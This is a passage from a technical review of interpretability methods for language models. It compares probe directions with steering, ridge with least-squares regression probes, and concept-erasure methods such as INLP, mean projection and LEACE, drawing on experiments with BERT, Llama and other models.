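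Steering still worked best at a larger *k* than detection did in all six combinations with matched texts. For truthfulness in Gemma, however, removing an instruction from the prompt unexpectedly cut the effect of the mean difference by two-thirds, and the direction at *k* = 1 then steered 30% better than the mean difference. The finding that steering works best at a larger *k* than detection is therefore more reliable than the claim that a good detector always steers poorly.

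The gap between the two directions was also smaller for a third concept, whether the model can answer a question. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards replying "I don't know" to questions that these models had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The mean difference increased the share of such replies by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe direction increased it by 32, 28 and 18 points.

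The directions for truthfulness came from the same dataset as the test questions, so they may not work as well on other data. Also, directions with equal side effects on neutral sentences may still have different side effects on the questions and reviews.

### How a tiny variance produces a large weight

Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions from a formula and always added a term to the variances. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, examined what happens without it. They studied regression probes, which predict a quantity such as a person's birth year. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction error. Ridge regression minimises that error plus a penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights.

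To derive the weights, Emneby and colleagues describe each activation by its coordinates along its principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that the coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. Each weight then becomes a separate problem. For one component, let *z*ⱼ be the coordinate of example *j* and *f*ⱼ its target value, both with their averages subtracted. The weight *w* minimises

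(*w z*₁ − *f*₁)² + … + (*w z*ₙ − *f*ₙ)² + λ*w*²

The derivative with respect to *w* is zero when *w*(Σ*z*ⱼ² + λ) = Σ*z*ⱼ*f*ⱼ, where Σ now means a sum over the *n* examples. Dividing by *n* gives

*w* = cov / (variance + λ/*n*)

Here "cov" is the coordinate's covariance with the target, and "variance" is the coordinate's variance. For a yes-or-no label, the covariances are proportional to the mean difference, and ridge regression gives exactly Sadeghi and Becker's family of directions, with λ/*n* in place of *k*τ.

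With λ = 0, a component's weight is its covariance with the target divided by its variance, so components that hardly vary can get large weights by chance. In a sample of *n* examples, a component unrelated to the target still has a covariance of typical size σ_z σ_f/√*n*, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Dividing by the variance σ_z² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_z√*n*), which grows without limit as σ_z shrinks.

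Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. The network uses one component, which has a standard deviation of 2 and a covariance of 0.8 with the target. Another component is irrelevant and has a standard deviation of 0.001.

| Component | Covariance in the sample | Weight with λ = 0 | Weight with λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the network | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
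| Irrelevant | about 0.00001 | about 11 | about 0.00001 |

Without a penalty, the irrelevant component gets a weight more than 50 times as large, and the probe direction is 89 degrees from the component the network uses. The predictions barely change, because a weight of 11 multiplied by a typical coordinate of 0.001 adds only about 0.01. But interventions stop working. If two inputs differ by 4 along the component the network uses, an interchange along the probe direction changes that component by only about 0.001. With λ = 10,000, λ/*n* is 1.25. Adding this to the used component's variance of 4 lowers its weight by only about a quarter. But 1.25 is more than a million times the irrelevant component's variance of 0.000001, so that component's weight falls almost to zero.

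### Two tests of ridge regression

Emneby and colleagues tested this explanation on two networks. One was a small transformer that predicts the next symbol in sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible prediction depends on the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, so the probes predicted these three probabilities. The researchers could check each intervention exactly because they could calculate the correct output for any set of probabilities.

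The other network was Llama-2-7B. The probes predicted people's year of birth, always between 1900 and 1999, from the network's activations for 8,000 names. The researchers then performed interchanges between pairs of people in the prompt "{name} was born in 19", and checked whether the model's prediction moved to the second person's birth decade.

In both cases, the intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the output after the intervention and the correct output. The reference method was DAS, which learns a direction or subspace from the outcomes of interchanges. The ridge penalty was the value that gave the lowest intervention loss.

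| Network and method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | – |
| Llama-2-7B, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
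| Llama-2-7B, DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.3 | – |

Least squares gave the lowest probe loss on both networks, but interventions along its directions had almost no effect. On Llama-2-7B, its intervention loss was the same as with no intervention. Ridge regression and DAS roughly halved that loss, which still leaves a typical error of more than two and a half decades. The directions they found are 26 degrees apart, which is close for a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular.

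In Llama-2-7B, the best ridge probe largely ignored the largest principal component, which had a variance of 25,570, so its agreement with DAS did not come from simply choosing the direction with the most variance. When λ became too large, the ridge direction moved away from DAS again and the intervention loss increased. To check whether the least-squares probe had found a useful combination of components, the researchers also restricted DAS to the 100 components that probe weighted most. This search found no direction that affected the model's prediction.

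Testing the probe on held-out examples would have revealed the problem in Llama-2-7B but not in the small transformer. With 80% of the Llama data used for training, the least-squares probe's loss rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge probe's loss rose from 0.27 to 0.28. In the small transformer, the least-squares probe predicted held-out examples about ten times better than the ridge probe, even though the least-squares direction had no effect on the output.

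Sampling noise cannot explain the main result for the small transformer, because the dataset contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for more than 90% of the probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues don't explain why this component covaries with the target. A variance this small could come from rounding error, but the formula would inflate the weight in the same way whatever the cause.

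The evidence for ridge regression is more limited than the evidence against least squares. The researchers chose the ridge penalty and the Llama layer based on intervention results, so the experiment shows that some ridge penalty gives a good direction, not that a researcher could find it from prediction accuracy alone. The evidence also comes from regression probes and only one large language model, whereas most probing uses logistic regression on yes-or-no labels. DAS is an imperfect reference too, because it can find directions that change the output through a dormant pathway.

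### Removing the features behind a probe or an output

The experiments described so far changed the activation along a chosen direction. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead removed the features that produce a probe's score. Their probes used the mean difference, so a poorly chosen classifier can't explain the results.

They approximated the feed-forward layers of Gemma-2-2B with a transcoder, which represents what these layers compute as a sum of features, with only a few active at a time. For each prompt, they used tracing to list the features that contributed most to the probe's score and those that contributed most to the model's choice of next word. They then removed either the features on only one list or those on both, and recorded the new probe score and how often the next word changed.

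| Concept | Original probe score | Probe features removed | Output features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0% of words changed) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity, removing the features that supported only the probe cut the probe's score by 60% and never changed the next word. Removing the features that supported only the output changed the next word every time but barely changed the probe's score. Sentiment showed the same pattern. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where most of the probe's score depended on features that also supported the output, and removing the probe-only features changed the next word a quarter of the time.

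The selection method makes some separation likely, because the features on the probe's list alone are those whose traced contribution to the next word was small. The lists also differ in size, with about 190 features for the toxicity probe alone and 350 for the output alone. Removing any several hundred features might change the next word, so random sets of the same size would be a useful control. Counting changed words also misses changes in probability too small to alter the model's first choice.

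These results are compatible with successful steering along a mean difference. A toxicity score can be irrelevant to the next word in a particular prompt, even though adding a large multiple of the same direction would change what the model writes. Palit and colleagues tested whether the features behind the score are necessary for the current output, while steering tests whether adding more of the direction is enough to change it.

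### Weakly decodable but important activations

In most of these examples, a probe finds information that has little effect on the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found both this mismatch and its reverse in vision transformers trained to count objects in images. These networks divide an image into patches and compute an activation for each patch and a summary activation for the whole image. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the count from these activations. They also replaced activations for one image with those for another to see whether the network's answer changed.

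In the middle layers, probes predicted the count poorly from the activations of patches that contained objects, yet replacing these activations strongly affected the answer. In the final layers, the probes were accurate, but replacing the activations had little effect. The count became decodable from the summary activation in the middle layers, but this activation did not strongly influence the answer until near the end of the network.

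One possible explanation is that each object patch in the middle layers contains part of the evidence, which the network hasn't yet combined. A probe can't determine the total from one part, but changing that part can still change the total. By the final layers, the network may already have copied the result into the summary activation, so the patches retain information it no longer uses. A researcher who intervened only where probes were most accurate would miss the patches in the layers where changing them affects the output most.

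## How do several probes together remove a property?

The experiments so far mostly changed activations along one direction at a time, which is rarely enough to remove a property from a layer. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe after each ablation. The new probe was always as accurate as the original, even when the ablation covered every row of the original probe's weights.

To remove a property completely, researchers either train many probes in succession, projecting out the directions each one uses before training the next, or calculate the directions to remove from class averages. The number of dimensions removed for the same property can differ by hundreds between the two methods.

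### Fit, project out, repeat

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove properties such as gender from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. It has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Project every activation onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which all its weighted sums are zero.
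3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value, or until a fixed number of rounds is complete.

For a yes-or-no property, the projection is the ablation to zero described earlier, so each round removes one dimension. For a property with *K* values, the classifier has *K* rows of weights, so a round can remove up to *K* dimensions. The activations no longer vary along the removed directions, so each new classifier's weights are perpendicular to the earlier ones, and the total number of dimensions removed is the sum over all rounds.

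The number of dimensions removed grows quickly. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP to remove gender from GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, and trained between 100 and 300 classifiers to remove it from representations of short biographies. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) applied INLP to 18 parts of speech in BERT. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions, but a new classifier still predicted parts of speech better than guessing the most common tag.

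Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender in word embeddings spans dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions, yet they had created their gender labels from just one. They ranked words along "he" minus "she" and took the 7,500 at each end. Removing ten hand-picked directions, including "she" minus "he", still let a linear classifier predict gender with 80.7% accuracy, while ten rounds of INLP reduced the accuracy to 54.4%.

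Correlations between directions can explain why the hand-picked ones did so badly. Words chosen for an extreme value along one direction also differ, on average, along every direction correlated with it. The mean difference between the two groups therefore may not point along the direction used to choose them, so projecting out that direction can leave much of the difference.

### The equal-means theorem

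A property is linearly erased when no linear predictor of it can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess. Belrose and colleagues proved that this happens if and only if every class has the same average activation. The theorem covers all non-negative losses that are convex in the prediction, including squared error and the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression.

Equal class means are sufficient because they prevent a linear predictor from achieving a lower loss than a constant output. The predictor's linearity makes its average output over a class equal to its output for the class's average activation, so equal means give every class the same average output. Since the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss over each class is at least the loss from giving that output to every example.

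Equal means are also necessary. Take logistic regression for a yes-or-no property that a share *p* of the examples have, and start from the best constant guess, with all weights at zero. The gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights is then

−*p*(1 − *p*)*d*

where *d* is the mean difference. Unless *d* is zero, moving the weights slightly towards *d* lowers the loss, so the classifier can do better than the constant guess.

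The theorem also gives the number of dimensions that a linear eraser must remove. With two classes, it only has to eliminate *d*, so one dimension is enough. With *K* classes, it has to eliminate the *K* − 1 differences between the first class's mean and each of the others, which span at most *K* − 1 dimensions. Erasing the 18 parts of speech therefore took 17 dimensions instead of 360. The number can be smaller. If the average activations for "small", "medium" and "large" lie on one line, for example, removing one dimension is enough for all three.

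### Mean projection and LEACE

The simplest way to make two means equal is to project out the difference between them. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, call this mean projection:

*h*′ = *h* − [(*d* · *h*)/(*d* · *d*)] *d*

For *K* classes, they use *K* − 1 differences between class means. Belrose and colleagues later proved that mean projection achieves linear erasure for two classes, but it usually changes the activations more than necessary. Their own method, LEACE, makes the smallest average squared change of any affine eraser (one that multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant):

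*r*(*h*) = *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix *W* whitens the activations, meaning it gives them a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. *P* keeps only the part of the whitened activation that covaries with the labels, and *W*⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE subtracts the result from the original activation.

For two classes, the formula becomes

*r*(*h*) = *h* − [*w* · (*h* − μ)/(*w* · *d*)] *d*, with *w* = Σ⁻¹*d*

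where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations together. The vector *w* points along Fisher's linear discriminant. LEACE therefore combines both of the directions that earlier sections compared, because the classifier determines how far each activation moves and the mean difference determines the line along which it moves.

In the earlier two-number example, the best classifier points along (4, 1), the mean difference along (1, 1), and the LEACE formula is

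*r*(*h*) = *h* − [(4*h*₁ + *h*₂)/5] (1, 1)

The table compares the methods. The last column gives the average squared length of the change to an activation.

| Method | Dimensions removed | New average with the concept | Accuracy of a refitted probe | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | 1 | (−0.18, 0.71) | 65% | 2.6 |
| INLP, two rounds | 2 | (0, 0) | 50% | 7.0 |
| Mean projection | 1 | (0, 0) | 50% | 4.5 |
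| LEACE | 1 | (0, 0) | 50% | 3.6 |

After the first round of INLP, the activations vary only along (1, −4). The two averages lie 0.73 on either side of zero, and the standard deviation is 1.96, so a new probe is right 65% of the time. The second round removes the only remaining direction, which sets every activation to (0, 0) and erases all other information along with the concept.

LEACE and the first round of INLP both move every activation onto the classifier's decision boundary. INLP moves each activation the shortest distance to the boundary, which puts the two class means at different points on it. LEACE moves the activations parallel to the difference between the class means, so both means end up at the same point.

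This oblique movement can make an activation longer. For example, LEACE changes (1, −1) to (0.4, −1.6), while mean projection leaves it unchanged. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of some models, the activations at certain layers grew without limit. They solved this by mixing the LEACE matrix with a perpendicular projection, and the mixture still keeps the means equal.

### Why INLP can need so many directions

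Projecting out a single direction *w* makes two class means equal only if *w* is parallel to their difference. INLP removes directions over several rounds, and the means become equal once their difference is a linear combination of the directions removed so far.

If every round uses Fisher's discriminant, we can calculate how many rounds this takes. Let Σ now be the covariance matrix within each class. The first round removes Σ⁻¹*d*, the second also brings in Σ⁻²*d*, the third Σ⁻³*d*, and so on. The vector *d* becomes a combination of these vectors after exactly *k* rounds, where *k* is the number of different variances among the principal components of the noise along which the class means differ. A layer with *k* = 300 would need 300 rounds, although removing one well-chosen direction would be enough. In practice, a researcher would stop earlier, when new classifiers no longer do noticeably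 better than guessing.

In the two-number example, the variances are 1 and 4, so INLP needs two rounds. If both variances were 1, the best classifier would be parallel to the mean difference and one round would be enough, even though the concept would still shift both numbers by the same amount as before. The number of rounds therefore depends on the noise as well as on how the network encodes the concept.

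Ravfogel and colleagues used support vector machines for the word embeddings, which is another reason for a mismatch. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that such a classifier depends mainly on the examples near the edge of each group and can ignore how the rest are distributed. The mean depends on all the examples, but a few outliers can pull it away from most of the group. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose projecting out the difference between two multidimensional medians, which protects against outliers but takes a lot of computation for long vectors.

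On the GloVe embeddings, one mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male from female words to 50.6%. INLP took 14 rounds to reach a similar level. Mean projection changed only 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words, compared with 43 for the full INLP procedure.

The extra INLP rounds seemed to have one benefit, which was to raise the correlation between the embeddings' similarities and human similarity judgments from 0.373 to 0.489. Ravfogel and colleagues had suggested that removing gender might explain the increase. To test this, Haghighatkhah and colleagues applied one mean projection followed by 34 projections along random directions, and the correlation averaged 0.478. Most of the increase therefore came from removing dimensions in general.

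If INLP removes many directions, then many successive classifiers could find some information about the label. The property may still occupy fewer dimensions than that, because a method that chooses its direction better may achieve the same linear erasure with only one.

### Means from a finite sample

The eraser uses class means estimated from examples, so it makes the means exactly equal only on the data used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the difference between the means that remains on new data. In whitened coordinates, the squared length of this difference grows in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, provided the original difference is large compared with the estimation error.

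For example, suppose an activation contains 768 numbers, the two classes are equally common, and the activations in each class are normally distributed. With 10,000 examples, the remaining difference is about 0.55 standard deviations, and the best possible linear classifier would be right about 61% of the time on new data. With 100,000 examples, its accuracy would be about 54%. A real probe would do worse unless it had enough data to find the remaining direction.

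Evaluating a probe on the data used to fit the eraser doesn't show whether a probe could still recover the property from new examples, because the theorem already determines the probe's accuracy on the fitting data.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran the refit check on three grammatical properties in BERT. In the order the table lists the properties, INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions. Mean projection and LEACE each removed 41, 45 and 12, one for each value of the property, although one direction in each set of mean differences is redundant.

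| Property | Most common value | Before erasure | After INLP | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.8% | 9.7% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2% | 90.0% | 10.8% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 31.8% | 92.4% | 33.9% | 24.1% | 25.9% |

All three methods removed most of what a linear probe could use. For the first two properties, the refitted probes were slightly more accurate than always guessing the most common value after mean projection and LEACE, but not after INLP. Sampling error may explain this, but a probe can also do better than that guess even when the means are exactly equal.

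### Equal means can hide a property

Suppose an activation is a single number. It is 0 for every input without the property, and −2 or 2, equally often, for inputs with it. Both classes are equally common and both averages are 0, so logistic regression can't beat a constant guess. But the rule "yes if the number is greater than 1" is right 75% of the time, because it correctly classifies all the inputs without the property and half of those with it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the number of errors is not a convex loss.

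A nonlinear classifier that uses the absolute value of the number makes no errors, because the absolute value is 2 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent.

Real embeddings also contain nonlinear information that linear erasure does not remove. A network with one hidden layer still predicted gender from GloVe embeddings with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP, and with 81.6% accuracy after one mean projection. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023) tested gender associations of words in BERT after linear erasure with RLACE in *Is Probing All You Need?*. The accuracy of a linear probe fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, but the correlation between a word's original gender bias and that of its nearest neighbours fell only from 0.638 to 0.601.

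However, the neighbour test doesn't measure gender alone. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a shared topic may be enough to keep "chemist" close to other scientific words that were originally biased towards men. The correlation can therefore stay high even if the embeddings no longer contain gender.

Removing nonlinear information is much harder. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues extended linear erasure with kernels, which let a linear method work on nonlinear combinations of the original numbers. Their method could stop a chosen kind of nonlinear classifier from predicting the concept, but not other kinds. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still describes the general problem as largely open.

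Newer methods do better in tests. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three additional kinds of nonlinear classifier predicted gender from erased representations of biographies with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. They could still predict profession with 73% to 75% accuracy. These results cover only the classifiers tested, whereas the equal-means theorem covers every linear predictor. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can guarantee protection against all nonlinear classifiers, because an activation could in principle contain the property in encrypted form.

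### Later layers can restore the property

The layers after an erasure are nonlinear, so they can make hidden information readable by a linear probe again. In the example with −2, 0 and 2, a layer could compute max(*h*, 0) and max(−*h*, 0), a common operation in neural networks. These add up to the absolute value of *h*, so a linear probe on the next layer would identify the property perfectly.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) found that a measure of an object's spatial extent recovered quickly after LEACE erased it. After one more attention sub-layer, which combines information from different parts of the input, a new probe explained 90.9% of the variance in this measure, compared with 91.2% without the erasure.

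Nonlinear computation may not be the only reason. The eraser had removed the linear relationship between the property and the average activation over all parts of the input, but the activations for individual parts could still contain linear information about the property, which the attention sub-layer could then combine.

To keep a property from returning, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit the erasers in layer order, each on activations computed with the earlier erasers already applied. Fitting them all on the unmodified network could fail, because each erasure changes the activations that later layers receive.

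### Properties that occur together

Linear erasure also removes part of anything correlated with the property. In the earlier coloured-bar example, the first number encodes orientation, the second encodes colour, and 90% of vertical bars are green. The mean difference for colour points along (0.8, 1), so it mixes the two. Projecting it out has the following effect on vertical bars:

| Bar | Original activation | After mean projection | Score for "vertical" before | Score for "vertical" after |
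|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, green | (1, 1) | (0.12, −0.10) | 2 | 0.24 |
| Vertical, red | (1, −1) | (1.10, −0.88) | 2 | 2.20 |

The network's score for "vertical" doesn't depend on colour, but erasing colour almost eliminates this score for green vertical bars. A researcher could mistake the drop for evidence that the network uses colour.

The erasure is also incomplete among vertical bars. Green and red bars now have the same average activation overall, but vertical green and red bars still have different activations, and a linear probe trained only on vertical bars would identify their colour perfectly. He and colleagues prove that if a property is correlated with a task label, no representation can linearly hide the property both overall and within each task class while also keeping a linear signal for the task.

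One test of LEACE used chest X-rays. The aim was to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping the information needed to diagnose a collapsed lung. Chest tubes appeared in 39% of the images with a collapsed lung and 1% of the others. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, and linear classifiers became worse at diagnosing a collapsed lung.

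Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated the problem of subgroups in their 2020 experiments on fair classification, where they trained each INLP classifier on examples from a single randomly chosen task class, such as one profession. The method of He and colleagues instead modifies LEACE to remove the covariance with the property within each task class, which removes at most two dimensions when the property and the task label are both binary. On the X-rays, this restored most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost.

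For the coloured bars, the modified method would remove only the second number and leave the score for "vertical" unchanged. Fitting the eraser requires labels for both colour and orientation. Colour would still be predictable from orientation, because guessing that a vertical bar is green would be right 90% of the time.

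## Do one direction and several probes lead to different conclusions?

They often do. If a researcher removes one probe direction and the output stays the same, the property looks irrelevant, even though a new probe may still find it. Removing hundreds of directions can badly degrade the output and make the property look essential, but the damage may have little to do with the property. For parts of speech in the language model BERT, the estimated effect of erasing the property has shrunk as researchers found ways to erase it with fewer directions.

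### Removing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if BERT uses a grammatical property to predict words, its predictions should get worse without that property. They applied INLP to the final layer's activations until a new probe scored within one percentage point of always guessing the property's most common value. They then had BERT predict words from the resulting activations.

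The experiment had two controls. The first removed random directions, as many as had been removed to erase the property. The second gave the correct value of the property back, as an extra vector of 32 numbers for each word, and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers in the second control, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop.

In the main experiment, BERT received the whole sentence, including the word it had to predict, and was right 94% of the time. The table shows its accuracy after each change.

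| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | After INLP | After random removal | After restoring the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
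| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

For grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 directions from activations that contain only 768 numbers, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. The result for broad parts of speech is more convincing, because INLP lowered accuracy by 32 points and removing random directions lowered it by only 4.

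Phrase boundaries show the opposite pattern. A probe detected the start of a phrase far better than guessing, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. BERT may still use it earlier in the network. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase-boundary information from earlier layers, removing it from the middle layers hurt predictions most.

Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the effect of removing it (rank correlation 0.09, p = 0.87). This is weak evidence, because with only six properties a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The result also depends on comparing raw accuracies. The probe for names is right 93.5% of the time, but always guessing the most common label would be right 86.1% of the time. If we subtract this baseline from each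 property's probe accuracy, the rank correlation with the effect of removal rises to 0.77.

The number of directions removed predicts the drop even better, since it puts the six properties in the same order as the drop does. The experiment therefore can't rank the properties by importance, and Elazar and colleagues don't claim it can.

Hiding the word to be predicted makes the task harder and closer to BERT's training. BERT's accuracy on hidden words was 57%. It fell to 33% when information about broad parts of speech was removed, but only to 55% when random directions were removed. The effect of removing part-of-speech information was largest for words with a grammatical role. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun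 or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it.

### Erasing part of speech with fewer directions

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only a mild effect before layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. They concluded that BERT's reliance on part of speech is concentrated in layer 11.

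The choice of control may explain part of this difference. Their random baseline removed 18 directions, so it is a fair comparison for LEACE, which removed 17, but not for INLP, which removed 360. Elazar and colleagues had compared INLP with removing an equal number of random directions at every layer, and also found the largest effect at layer 11 when BERT could see the word. When the word was hidden, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and in layer 12. The most important layer therefore depends on the prediction task as well as the erasure method.

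Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared INLP, mean projection and LEACE on the final layer. INLP removed hundreds of directions, while the other two removed fewer than 50. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each removal. The figures in brackets give its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
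|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.1% (12.3%) | 12.3% (56.5%) | 61.9% (89.7%) |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

For broad parts of speech, the estimated loss was 32 points in the original study, 21 in the repetition, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. All four removals did more damage than their random controls, which indicates that BERT uses linearly decodable information about part of speech. However, the largest estimate of how much depends on that information is eight times the smallest.

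For the other two properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so the repeated INLP experiment failed its control. This control may be too harsh, though. In the version with hidden words, INLP chose 738 and 900 directions for these properties, but they overlapped so much that removing them lowered the number of independent dimensions by only 425 and 440. Random directions rarely overlap like this, so removing the same number of them eliminates many more dimensions. The average cosine similarity to the original activations was about 0.5 after INLP, but only 0.19 and −0.03 after the random removals. The failed control therefore leaves open whether BERT uses these properties.

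Mean projection and LEACE avoid this difficulty because removing a few dozen random directions hardly affects BERT. Restoring the property also brought accuracy back to almost 97% with mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% for grammatical relations with INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report each result from a single run, though they say the runs they repeated gave similar results.

A smaller effect isn't necessarily more accurate. LEACE can leave nonlinear information that later layers use, so Belrose and colleagues also erased parts of speech at every layer of larger language models. They compared LEACE with an older method, SAL, which also makes the class means equal but does not adjust for correlations between the numbers in the activation. The table shows prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss for a model that uses only how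 common each token is.

| Model | No change | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL and LEACE both guarantee linear erasure on the data used to fit them, but SAL did far more damage. Belrose and colleagues concluded that they would have overestimated the effect of part of speech if they had used only SAL. LEACE may overestimate it too. Three of the four Pythia models they tested did worse after LEACE than a model that uses only token frequencies, and losing only part-of-speech information should not make a language model that bad.

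### Separate directions for nouns and verbs

It isn't obvious how much predicting any word in a sentence should depend on part of speech. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses a task that BERT can't solve without grammatical number. BERT has to choose between "goes" and "go" in a sentence such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", and the right choice depends on whether "boy" is singular or plural.

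Lasri and colleagues ran INLP separately on nouns, verbs, hidden verbs, and a mixture of nouns and verbs. Linear probes could predict grammatical number almost perfectly in all these groups, though for hidden verbs only from the middle layers on. The researchers then applied each set of projections either to the subject or to the position of the hidden verb.

Removing the directions learned from nouns damaged agreement at the subject's position but had little effect at the verb's. Removing the directions learned from verbs had no effect at the subject's position. The verb directions are a stricter control than random directions, because INLP was used in the same way to find both the noun and verb directions, and for the same property. The results suggest that the damage came from removing number information in the form BERT uses for that kind of word, and that BERT stores the number of nouns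 and verbs along different directions.

The directions learned from the mixture affected the subject but had little effect at the verb's position. A researcher who used only these directions could have concluded that BERT does not need number information there. One possible reason for the small effect is that singular and plural activations can have the same average over the whole mixture but different averages among verbs, as with the coloured bars.

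The layers where the interventions worked also show how the information moves. Erasing number from the subject lowered agreement accuracy up to layer 8, while erasing it at the verb's position lowered accuracy only in the last few layers, by which point BERT had apparently copied the information there. Lasri and colleagues then blocked attention, which lets one position in the text take information from another. Blocking it between the verb and the subject lowered accuracy by only about 10 points, while blocking all attention to the subject lowered it by up to about 40. Much of the information must therefore reach the verb through other words.

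### Refitting the probe after removing one direction

These experiments removed enough directions to make a new probe fail or nearly fail. Many researchers instead remove only the direction of the original probe, and treat a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the network uses the property and a small drop as evidence that it does not. Jiang tested this procedure on networks that read a sequence and solve one of three tasks at every step:

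- Parity: decide whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- S3: track the order of three objects through a series of swaps and rotations, with six possible orders.
- Dyck-2: count how many brackets are currently open, from 0 to 10.

Jiang used 60 networks, covering five designs, three tasks and four random seeds. The designs were a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a network that updates a running state as it reads) and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Each network had four layers and 128 numbers per activation. The property it was probed for was always the answer to its task, so a network that solved the task must have used that property somewhere. The tasks are therefore a useful test of the procedure, because a method is wrong if it shows no effect at the layer that supplies the answer.

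Jiang measured each effect as a relative drop, the share of the network's advantage over guessing that disappears. Guessing on Parity is right half the time, so a fall in accuracy from 100% to 60% is a relative drop of 0.8.

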